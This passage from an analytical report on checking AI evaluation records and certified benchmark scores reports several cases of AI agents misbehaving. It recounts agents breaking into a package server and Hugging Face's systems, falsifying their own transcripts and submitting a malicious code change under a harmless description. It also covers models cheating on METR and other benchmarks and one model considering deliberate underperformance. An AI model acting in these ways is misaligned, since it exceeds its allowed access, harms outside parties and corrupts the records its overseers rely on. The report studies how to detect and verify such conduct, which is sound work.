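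This explains the two figures in the investigators' summary. They believe the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts capture only "a bit over 90%" of it.

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about both:

| Measure | Found | Exact 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from agents in the set | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to almost 100% |
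| Messages whose writing action is in the transcripts | 93 of 100 | 86.1% to 97.1% |

If the true share by agent were 94.6 per cent, about one sample in 40 would still have 99 or more traceable messages. "Well over 95%" is a fair best estimate, but this sample does not rule out a share slightly below 95 per cent. The share of actions captured could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent.

Wijk and colleagues checked the second figure another way, by estimating how much activity the resets had erased. Their first calculation gave 7.5 per cent. They considered this too high and settled on 3 to 4 per cent, which fits the sample. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the adjustment, so readers can't check it.

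The test counts messages, so an agent that posted 1,000 times has 1,000 times the weight of an agent that posted once. It also covers only one board, and agents communicated in other places, including elsewhere on the package server and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages on the server. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. The test does not cover actions that left no message on the board, such as reading a stolen file and telling nobody.

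The reverse comparison would look on the board for each message that the transcripts show being posted, to find messages that someone had deleted. The investigators built a database of messages from the transcripts for a different purpose. It held about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, while the board held about 70,000 messages and files. They attribute the excess mostly to posts that agents attempted but failed to send, and partly to duplicates. Deleted messages would also add to the excess, and only matching messages one by one would distinguish them from failed posts and duplicates.

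The investigators searched the transcripts for attempts to delete or edit messages and found some, but none that succeeded. However, OpenAI says the agents stole administrator access to the package server on 13 July, and it did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators had no transcripts from most of the week in between. They thought deletion was unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to delete messages.

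The test is also limited because OpenAI supplied both records. The board helps reveal gaps that resets or agents left in the transcripts, but it is a weak check on OpenAI, because anyone who removed an agent's transcript along with its messages would leave two records that still agreed. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but the test couldn't have detected it.

### What the investigators tested and what OpenAI told them

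| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents in the set wrote nearly all the messages on the board | Tested on 100 messages |
| The reconstructed times of actions are usually accurate | Tested on about 139,000 known times, plus 20 exact times from OpenAI |
| The agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July | Hugging Face's report, supported by the transcripts |
| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI's attestation |
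| A server rebuild on 6 July erased the earlier messages | OpenAI's attestation |
| No critical steps are missing between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's attestation, plus one transcript from 26 June |
| The main model was never intended for release | OpenAI's statement |

Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of redaction. The tracing test also gives OpenAI's attestation some support, because removing many transcripts, or many of the actions that posted messages, would have lowered the score. The test would not reveal the removal of a passage unrelated to the board. Even if the attestation is accurate, it covers only what OpenAI did to the transcripts, not the entries that agents falsified during their runs.

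The investigators estimated the times of individual actions themselves, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They located moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them from neighbouring ones. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of predictions fell within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test was easier than the real task because known times tend to cluster.

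The results also fit OpenAI's technical report, which the investigators didn't see before publication. The investigators date the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to about 09:40 on 10 July and the first successful commands on Hugging Face's servers to about 16:00 on 11 July. OpenAI gives the times as 09:41 and 16:07. This agreement is useful, but the two accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI had read drafts of the investigators' report and both accounts draw on records that OpenAI held.

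### AI analysts and their errors

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and read selected passages themselves. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

The AI analysts wrote well over 1,000 pages. The investigators checked what they could and found a number of errors, some of them only after a delay:

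- One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for deception overlooked the falsified entries. A later search for tampering led to at least 96 affected transcripts but missed others, including that of the agent that started the board.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
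- An agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the concern.

The missed cases make 96 a minimum. In the last error, the analyst instead adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that their anecdotes may therefore make the agents look less deceptive, or more impressive, than they were. They noticed no case of the analysts lying to them, but could not rule it out.

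An error rate is hard to calculate from this list because the investigators don't say how many of the analysts' claims they checked by hand. In the coding-agent experiments by Dai and colleagues, models missed many planted alterations, which is another reason for caution when a search finds nothing. The statement that no agent successfully edited its past transcript rests largely on such searches. The investigators also ran out of time to read much of the output of three of their twelve searches, including the final one for attempts to evade security checks.

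They argue that the alternative was no comparable investigation, since people could not have covered this much material in the time. That seems right for a six-day investigation, but the argument is weaker for a longer one, in which people could read a random sample of transcripts in full and measure how often the analysts were wrong.

### Which logs survived

Hugging Face had a record of the attack that did not come from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running AI analysts over "the full attacker action log", which contained more than 17,000 events. A later timeline makes a weaker claim about completeness, describing a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July that the company was "able to recover" (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

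Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, an isolated computing environment they had used. The record is therefore independent of OpenAI but not of the attackers. Hugging Face also had alerts from its own systems. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying it had to connect thousands of faint signals across several systems.

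The completeness test at OpenAI did not use Hugging Face's log. Matching the 17,600 actions against the transcripts would have tested OpenAI's records against another company's evidence and covered actions that no agent mentioned on the board.

OpenAI's account of its own logs differs in two places from what the investigators report. The first concerns messages from before 7 July. OpenAI told the investigators that switching to a new package server on 6 July had wiped the old board. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that it took the old server offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept the old disks. In that case, some or all of the earlier messages may have survived. The technical report quotes a message from 12 May, so OpenAI kept at least some record of the earlier messages, perhaps in transcripts. The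 investigators saw one transcript from before the rebuild and no board messages sent between 26 June and 6 July.

The second difference is about whether tampering affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed did. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, and they believed that any grader reading transcripts would have seen the same kind of transcript. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different log, or OpenAI may have been describing other attempts. If an unaltered log exists, comparing it with the 96 transcripts would show what the agents had changed. The investigators could not pursue this because they first saw OpenAI's report when both reports came out on 26 August, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

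The records also led to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack in similar terms. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many agents already believed their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. This conclusion depends on the agents' written reasoning and messages to each other, neither of which Hugging Face could see in full. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, though it relies on the passages the AI analysts chose.

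### Watching a test while it runs

Investigators who arrive two weeks later can only read the records others have kept. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was in a better position during a test in July 2026, when live monitoring caught unusual traffic. Someone monitoring a run can record events directly and stop the run before it does more damage.

OpenAI also had live monitoring, which raised an alarm before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning of the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic brought the server down, and the responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests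 on 7 July. It acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the message board at the time.

OpenAI's tools detected the behaviour almost two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but its staff did not treat it as a reason to end the tests. The difference between the two cases is therefore not simply that one organisation was watching. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and connected it to staff who can end an experiment at any hour. It claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it publishes no test results for that claim, and the outside investigation's terms excluded safeguards.

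In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could be present before an incident, which would remove the delay that Wijk and colleagues faced. However, they would need their own copy of events as the agents act, or at least regular checkpoints of the logs, and the right to publish what they find. Otherwise, they would only be reading exported transcripts.

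## Evaluation scores certified by someone who did not watch the runs

An evaluator with exported transcripts at least has an account of each run, but someone who certifies a benchmark score often has only the total, a description of the configuration (model version, harness, prompts and time limits) and perhaps the run logs.

Outside assessments of AI companies can depend on such scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up research at the company. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, one of METR's main pieces of evidence was Anthropic's own test scores for every model it has built, including three internal ones. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five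 tasks itself over ten business days of access to the model, although Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

An evaluation score means little unless the configuration is reported with it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns new skills, but only 62.7 per cent in the benchmark's neutral harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both scores are genuine, but a certificate that gave either one without naming the harness would mislead readers.

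### What a pass or fail leaves out

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that nobody should rely on an agent's score until someone has studied the logs behind it. Their position paper names three dangers. The score may misstate the agent's ability, the ability may not carry over to real use, and a good score may hide dangerous conduct. They collect examples from several evaluators:

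| Recorded result | What the logs showed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents solved a hacking challenge | They had found the answer in an online write-up | Too high |
| Agents fixed a software bug | They had looked up a later version of the code in the project's history | Too high |
| Agents failed hacking tasks | The standard set-up lacked some software packages, and adding them raised performance by 10% | Too low |
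| Claude Opus 4.5 failed tasks in CORE-Bench | The grader's numerical limits were too strict, which understated accuracy by 17% | Too low |
| OpenAI's o3 answered honestly | It had first considered underperforming on purpose | None, but relevant to safety |

A useful log has to include the agent's full instructions as well as its actions, because a reader needs the instructions to judge whether the agent cheated. Grading can also go wrong, so the log should include what the grader received, the rules it applied and its decision.

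Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on τ-Bench Airline, in which agents serve simulated airline customers under a written policy. Using results from 13 models, they began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks that gave stronger agents unusual trouble. Two language models then judged from the logs whether the failures were fair, and people checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

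The usual score on this benchmark estimates how often an agent would complete a task in all of several attempts, here five. This is a strict measure, since an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time completes all five attempts only 33 per cent of the time. The average score rose from 20.8 per cent on all 50 tasks to 40.0 per cent on the 25 sound ones, which implies an average of about 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks. The method partly explains the size of the rise, because the rubric for finding faults was applied only to failed runs and so could not detect a task whose grader passes bad work.

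Deciding which tasks are faulty also takes judgement. An Amazon team had flagged 24 of the same 50 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41. The two language models flagged 35 and 33, including most of the faulty tasks but also many that the manual check found sound. The benchmark's page on a Princeton leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, now carries a warning that 24 of the tasks have known faults.

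The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently despite roughly equal scores. In the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections, including that it would be better to fix the benchmarks. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut. METR's experience supports this reply. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes changing or removing tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to game. Five months later, a model still found ways to cheat on the revised set.

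A benchmark has to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters how the agent got its answers, despite another objection that a correct answer should count however the agent got it. Getting an answer right by finding it online is weak evidence of how the agent will do on a job where nobody has published the answer.

The last objection is that log analysis depends on language models that make mistakes and cost money. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a log is much easier than acting over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely is more informative than doing extra runs. This is reasonable for a well-defined question with human checks, but the excess flags on τ-Bench show why those checks matter. The method can detect a score that misrepresents the log, but because it assumes the log is accurate, it can't detect a false log,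 such as the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified.

### One test, three time horizons

A correct total can leave the main question open even when the evaluator ran the test and read the logs. METR measures coding agents by their 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

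METR (2026) reported in June that Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

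| How METR counts runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change an agent's measured time horizon. Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly in three runs, fails honestly in three and cheats its way to a pass in four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, so the task is beyond its 50 per cent horizon. If the evaluator discards the four cheating runs, the rate is 3 out of 6, and the task is exactly at the horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10, and the horizon is longer than 20 hours.

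Counting cheating as failure gives the agent no credit for tasks that it could have solved honestly but didn't. Counting it as success measures whether the agent can get a pass by any means. Discarding the runs with cheating requires assuming that they were otherwise like the rest, and for Sol this left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Under all three rules, cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

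METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Although METR had run its own test, it therefore relied partly on scores from runs it had not observed. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

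A certificate for "11.3 hours" would be accurate under METR's usual rule, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know that another defensible rule gives a figure six times as large. The certificate should state which rule was used and how many runs the rule affected. Better still, it should include the result of each run and mark the runs that involved cheating, so that readers can apply a different rule.

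### A score signed by the hardware

All of this assumes that the score came from the model and test named in the certificate. A signer who received only a total cannot confirm that, but a trusted execution environment can provide some evidence. This is a protected area of a computer that runs a program in isolation and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what happens inside. The chip contains a signing key designed to resist extraction, which it uses to sign fingerprints of the software it has loaded.

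Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model when the developer won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the test:

1. The protected area starts from published software, creates an encryption key and issues a signed statement of both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
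3. The protected area takes fingerprints of everything it received, runs the test and calculates one overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to those fingerprints, and the protected area publishes it in a transparency log.
5. A user can later talk to the model inside another protected area, which checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud. The team used a compressed version, which stores numbers less precisely, so that the model would fit into memory. The table shows its accuracy on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

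| Set-up | Words or parts of words per second | Price per 100,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same model unprotected, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Same model unprotected, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these prices, the protected test costs about 48 times as much as a normal one on a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the unprotected four-core set-up with the graphics processor. Most of the cost therefore comes from using ordinary processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Such processors existed in 2025, but the protection did not extend across several of them, which limited the size of the model.

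Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have broken the protection on some chips, for example by observing side effects of the computation or by giving the processor false information about its memory. An auditor can repeat the test on hardware from several makers so that a checker can choose which maker to trust. But each additional copy increases the risk of a leak, because breaking just one of the chips can expose the model or the questions.

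The protocol also cannot prove that the compressed model scores the same as the original, only that it came from the original. In the prototype, the two scores differed.

The team tested question answering and text tasks, not agents. An agent also uses tools and websites, and the protected area cannot measure any that run outside it. The published statement contains only a single total. If Sol had taken METR's test inside a protected area, the chip could have signed any of the three time horizons, depending on the rule in the test code.

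### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a computation was done correctly without seeing its secret inputs. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave what they describe as the first end-to-end demonstration of zero-knowledge proofs for evaluations of arbitrary models.

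The developer translates the model's arithmetic into a form that the proof system can handle. The developer then runs the test as usual and generates a proof for each output that it came from a model whose parameters have a certain fingerprint. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the parameters. The developer can publish the outputs so that readers can calculate the score themselves, or keep them private and add a proof that the score was calculated correctly.

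This removes the need to trust the hardware maker, but it takes an enormous amount of computing. The largest language model in the paper's list of examples had 250,000 parameters, 1/32,000 as many as the Llama model above. One proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte key, although checking it took under three seconds. Each word or part of a word that a language model writes needs a separate proof, so an answer with 100 of these pieces would take about 77 hours of proving, though a developer could spread the work over many machines.

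South and colleagues cited two newer systems, zkLLM and ZKML, that were fast enough to make proofs possible for small language models. A year later, Schnabl and colleagues still described zero-knowledge proofs of model outputs as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach.

A proven score shows that a model with that performance exists, but not that customers are using it. South and colleagues suggest that a customer could challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from the model with the published fingerprint. The provider answers normally and generates a proof only when challenged, which avoids most of the work of generating proofs. Each proof covers only the challenged answer, but random challenges make it risky for a provider to switch models.

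Agents are also harder to cover here. South and colleagues explain that for coding tests, a fully private proof would have to include running the model's code as well as generating it.

| Question about a score | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Did this model produce these outputs? | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes |
| Did the stated scoring rule give this total? | Yes, if the scoring code ran inside | Yes, if the proof covers scoring or the outputs are public |
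| Did outside tools and websites behave as described? | No | No |
| Are the tasks and the answer key correct? | No | No |
| Did the operator discard other runs? | No | No |

A hardware-signed score on τ-Bench Airline would still have included the 25 faulty tasks. South and colleagues likewise write of their own method that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

### The best of five runs

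Even if the hardware signs every run correctly, the operator can choose which run to show. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed model scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 per cent in three set-ups. They attribute the differences to randomness in text generation. The average is 50.9 per cent, but an operator who kept only the best result could truthfully certify 52.6.

Suppose a model gets half its answers right in the long run, and a customer requires 53 per cent on a 500-question test. If each answer is like a coin toss, scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. A single run reaches 53 per cent about one time in ten. If one run passes with probability p, at least one of k runs passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

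| Runs made | Average of the best score | Chance that at least one reaches 53% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 52.6% | 40% |
| 20 | 54.2% | 87% |

If a model that should usually fail is run 20 times, at least one run will usually pass, and every signature on that passing score will be valid. The coin-toss assumption exaggerates this effect for a model that answers many questions the same way every time. The three scores above have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which is close to the assumed figure, but this is a very small sample and the scores came from different machines.

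An operator who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill would keep the lowest score instead. Operators can sometimes select a score without extra runs. With Sol's results, an operator could have chosen among three time horizons by choosing a rule afterwards.

Discarding a run is legitimate when it failed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a network failure or a crashed test machine. But an operator who sees the scores before deciding which runs to discard can find a reason to drop the bad ones.

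### Committing, counting and re-running

The operator can remove much of this freedom by committing to a plan before the first run. The plan lists the model's fingerprint, the versions of the test and harness, the prompts, the number of runs, how to handle crashes and cheating, and how to combine the runs into a score. The operator saves the plan in a file with a long random number, so that nobody can work out the plan by guessing, and gives the file's fingerprint to an outside party. After the runs, the operator reveals the file, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the plan has not changed.

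A commitment doesn't forbid a sensible correction, but it exposes one, as it did when Dai and colleagues departed from their registered scoring script.

An operator could still register 20 plans, carry them all out and reveal only the best result. The outside party should therefore publish a list of all the plans and expect a result for each, or a reason for its absence. The operator could also practise in private and register a plan only after finding a favourable configuration. A single registered run would then at least have to succeed again, without the luck that made one of the practice runs look good.

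Unregistered runs can only be caught if someone other than the tester counts the runs. When a model provider's customer runs the test, the provider has its own record of the calls. But when a developer tests its own model on public questions, no outsider can count the attempts. A separate organisation can solve this by keeping the questions secret and running the test itself, or by releasing a fresh set for each registered run. The developer can still practise on similar questions, but it can't pick the best of several attempts at the real ones.

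The log that Schnabl and colleagues propose could help count runs. Their protected area publishes one signed statement when it starts and another with the result. If both went into a log that the operator could not edit, a start without a result would reveal an abandoned run. Schnabl and colleagues don't propose this use, and the first statement would need to name the model and the test, which the protected area has not yet received when it starts. The log would also miss runs on ordinary machines.

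An outside evaluator can check the score more directly by re-running part of the test. After the operator has committed to its results, the evaluator picks tasks at random and runs them on its own machines with the stated configuration. The operator must not know the selection in advance, or it could report those results accurately and falsify the rest. Since a model's answers vary between runs, the evaluator compares success rates rather than individual answers.

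Suppose an operator claims 80 per cent and the true rate is 60. In 50 re-run tasks, the evaluator would expect 40 successes if the claim were true but gets about 30, a gap too large to blame on chance. Fifty tasks would not expose an operator who kept the best of five runs, because that adds only 2.6 points in the example above, while a score on 50 such questions has a standard deviation of 7 points. Re-running is good at catching invented or badly inflated scores, and the count of runs has to deal with subtler selection. (The number of tasks to re-run is a sampling problem, which a later section covers.)

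The evaluator also needs access to the same model, which the outside investigators at OpenAI did not have. A developer could give the evaluator a different model from the one it tested, unless the evaluator can check the model's fingerprint with one of the methods above.

Re-running a test repeats any faults in it. Agents would fail the faulty τ-Bench tasks again, and the second score would seem to confirm the first. The evaluator therefore still has to analyse the logs, but for the re-run tasks it can use logs it recorded itself.

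## Signed statements in court: foreclosure affidavits and the Post Office Horizon system

Witnesses in court sometimes have to explain under oath what they checked, which people who certify benchmark scores rarely have to do. Two disputes over computer records produced sworn evidence of how much the signers knew. In the United States, employees of mortgage companies swore to loan documents they had barely read. In the United Kingdom, the Post Office used data from a computer system called Horizon to prosecute people who ran its branches, and staff of the supplier, Fujitsu, vouched for the data in standard wording.

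### What a foreclosure signer checked

In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take and sell the home of a borrower in default. Judges often decide these cases from written evidence, mainly an affidavit, or sworn written statement, of how much the borrower owes. Servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments, employed people to sign these affidavits.

Jeffrey Stephan led a team of 14 that prepared such documents at GMAC Mortgage. In June 2010, a lawyer for Nicole Bradbury, a Maine homeowner, questioned him about an affidavit in her case. He didn't remember signing it, but he described his routine, according to the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010). An outside law firm wrote each affidavit and supplied the figures. Stephan's staff printed it and stamped his name on it without verifying the contents. He compared the main figures with GMAC's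 computer system, signed the affidavit, and handed it back for a notary to complete.

| What the Bradbury affidavit stated or implied | What Stephan testified about his practice |
|---|---|
| He had custody and control of the loan records | He could read them on a computer but had no control over the system |
| The attached copy of the loan note was true and correct | He didn't check whether the exhibits were there, and didn't inspect them |
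| The borrower owed the stated amounts | He compared them with the computer system "in general terms" |
| He had signed before a notary | He did not appear before the notary |

Stephan agreed that, apart from the balances and the due date, he did not know whether any part of an affidavit was true. He also did not know how GMAC entered payments into its system or kept the data accurate.

He estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, with about 400 requests arriving each day, or one for every 72 seconds of an eight-hour day. He also testified that he checked the figures on every affidavit, which took five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, he could have signed at most 96 affidavits in eight hours. Both statements can be true only if most of the 400 were simpler documents, such as mortgage assignments. The deposition gives no breakdown by type.

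Stephan's pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following GMAC's procedures. His testimony therefore suggests that the problem lay more in how GMAC organised the work than in one rogue employee.

### A false attestation and a false record

A false attestation misstates what the signer did or knows, such as whether he inspected the exhibits, while a false record misstates the events, such as how much the borrower has paid. Either can occur without the other, since a signer can swear falsely that he checked a balance that is correct, or swear truthfully that he checked company records that are wrong.

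GMAC admitted only to false attestations. In a statement quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, the company blamed a "procedural error" and said its review so far had found no misstated balances or defaults. Its parent company, Ally, said the signers had relied on the knowledge of other staff and agents, according to HousingWire's *Former GMAC servicer Ally cleans foreclosure process citing defects*. Ally also told its agents to pause evictions in 23 states. Critics of the servicers called the affidavits perjury.

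A new signer can correct a false attestation. In Vermont, GMAC had won a foreclosure judgment based on one of Stephan's affidavits. Judge Toor (2010) recounts in *GMAC Mortgage, LLC v. Jones* that GMAC later submitted an amended version because the original "may not have been executed on personal knowledge". But if the balance was wrong, a second signer who read the same computer system would swear to the same wrong balance. Finding the error requires a record from outside the servicer, such as the borrower's bank statements.

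A false attestation does damage even when the record is right, because the court relies on a check that nobody made. Suppose 50 of 1,000 affidavits contain a wrong balance. If the signer checks them and rejects 40 of the 50, 10 of the remaining 960 are wrong, or about 1 per cent. If the signer signs all 1,000 without checking, the error rate stays at 5 per cent, and the judge cannot tell from the signatures that the check was skipped.

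### What the federal review could measure

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and three other regulators reported on their examination of 14 mortgage servicers, which together handled more than two-thirds of the US market. They found that signers often had not personally checked the documents and lacked the knowledge they swore to have. Some documents mentioned an oath that nobody had administered. These findings came mainly from interviews and the servicers' own assessments, so they are good evidence of how the servicers worked, but not of how many attestations were false.

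Examiners read about 2,800 loan files. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. At some servicers, the amounts in the affidavits differed from the servicer's own records, typically by less than $500. Nearly half of these differences were to the borrower's disadvantage.

The examiners also found more serious errors. A small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or had qualified for a trial change to the loan's terms. In some other cases, law firms claimed that a loan note was lost or destroyed although the proper documents existed, and those claims would have been false however well informed the signer was.

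On the whole, the review supports GMAC's claim that most of its borrowers were in default, but the evidence has two major limitations. Examiners chose files partly in response to complaints and partly by judgement, so the sample can't show how many foreclosures were wrongful across the industry. They also compared affidavits mostly with the servicers' own records and did not fully analyse each loan's payment history. If a servicer had credited a payment to the wrong loan, its records and the affidavit would still agree. The regulators acknowledge that they may have missed such cases.

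The Federal Reserve later told the House Financial Services Committee that the weaknesses showed "a pattern of misconduct and negligence". The regulators ordered every servicer to hire an independent firm to review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010. In February 2012, the five largest servicers, including Ally, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. In January 2013, the regulators ended most of the independent reviews early in exchange for payments from the servicers. The settlements provided money for borrowers but did not establish how often the debts were wrong.

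### Fujitsu's audit store

Subpostmasters run most UK post office branches as independent businesses, and they were personally responsible for shortfalls. From about 2000, the Horizon computer system kept the branches' accounts. When the cash in a branch didn't match Horizon's figure, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting.

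In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019), a High Court case brought by 555 subpostmasters against the Post Office, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the reliability of Horizon. The public inquiry, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), has published the judgment among its evidence.

Horizon sent a record of activity at each branch counter, including the keys pressed, to an audit store. Nobody should have been able to change data once it was there, though authorised staff could read it as often as they liked. The Post Office had no direct access, so it sent requests to Fujitsu, whose staff extracted the data and sometimes supplied a witness statement with it. Fujitsu charged a fee for each request above a certain number a year, apparently hundreds of pounds.

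Andy Dunks, a security analyst at Fujitsu, gave evidence about these extractions. His statement listed 12 controls meant to protect the data. One paragraph stated that, to the best of his knowledge, the system had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the information in it. Under questioning, he was not sure which system that paragraph referred to.

Almost the same paragraph appeared in statements by two other Fujitsu employees for the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster. Dunks at first denied that Fujitsu had a standard line, then accepted that the paragraph might come from its standard witness statement. He testified that his job was to extract the data and pass it on securely, and that "It's not our concern of what's in the data."

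Fraser found that Dunks had tried to mislead the court about the standard wording, and had signed the paragraph "without any independent knowledge" of whether it was true. Dunks knew how Fujitsu extracted the data, and if he had confined his statement to that, he could have given useful evidence that nobody had altered the data between the store and the court.

### Why an intact seal did not prove the accounts

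A seal can protect data only from the moment the data enters the audit store. Suppose a branch receives £1,000 in cash and a software fault enters the delivery twice. Horizon then shows £2,000 in the branch, and the subpostmaster appears to owe the missing £1,000. The audit store preserves both entries, and every extraction passes its controls.

Horizon had faults that created false shortfalls. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The subpostmasters' expert put the number much higher, and Fraser also found more than 12. Fraser concluded that there was a material risk that Horizon had caused any given unexplained shortfall between 2000 and 2017. He did not decide which individual shortfalls were real, and he accepted that the version in use since 2017 was far more robust.

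Fraser also lists gaps and duplicates in the store of sealed audit data among Horizon's failures. Elsewhere he describes audit data as a complete and accurate record, which is consistent if he means what such data should be.

Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete branch transactions remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for the system, confirmed that an inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. An investigator would need a log of the support staff's actions to find out whether anyone had done this.

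| Period | What Fujitsu's logs of its most privileged users contained |
|---|---|
| Before 2009 | Fujitsu kept no such logs |
| 2009 to July 2015 | Only the times when users logged on and off |
| After July 2015 | Entries that both sides' experts considered no useful evidence of remote access |

Staff documented some changes separately, but wrote a large share of these documents afterwards. Often, the person who raised a change was also meant to monitor it.

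With logs like these, an investigator could seldom prove or rule out that someone had altered a particular branch's accounts. Under the decision rule that Zhao's team proposes for agents, the verdict would often have been "undecidable", but in practice the subpostmaster bore the consequences of the uncertainty.

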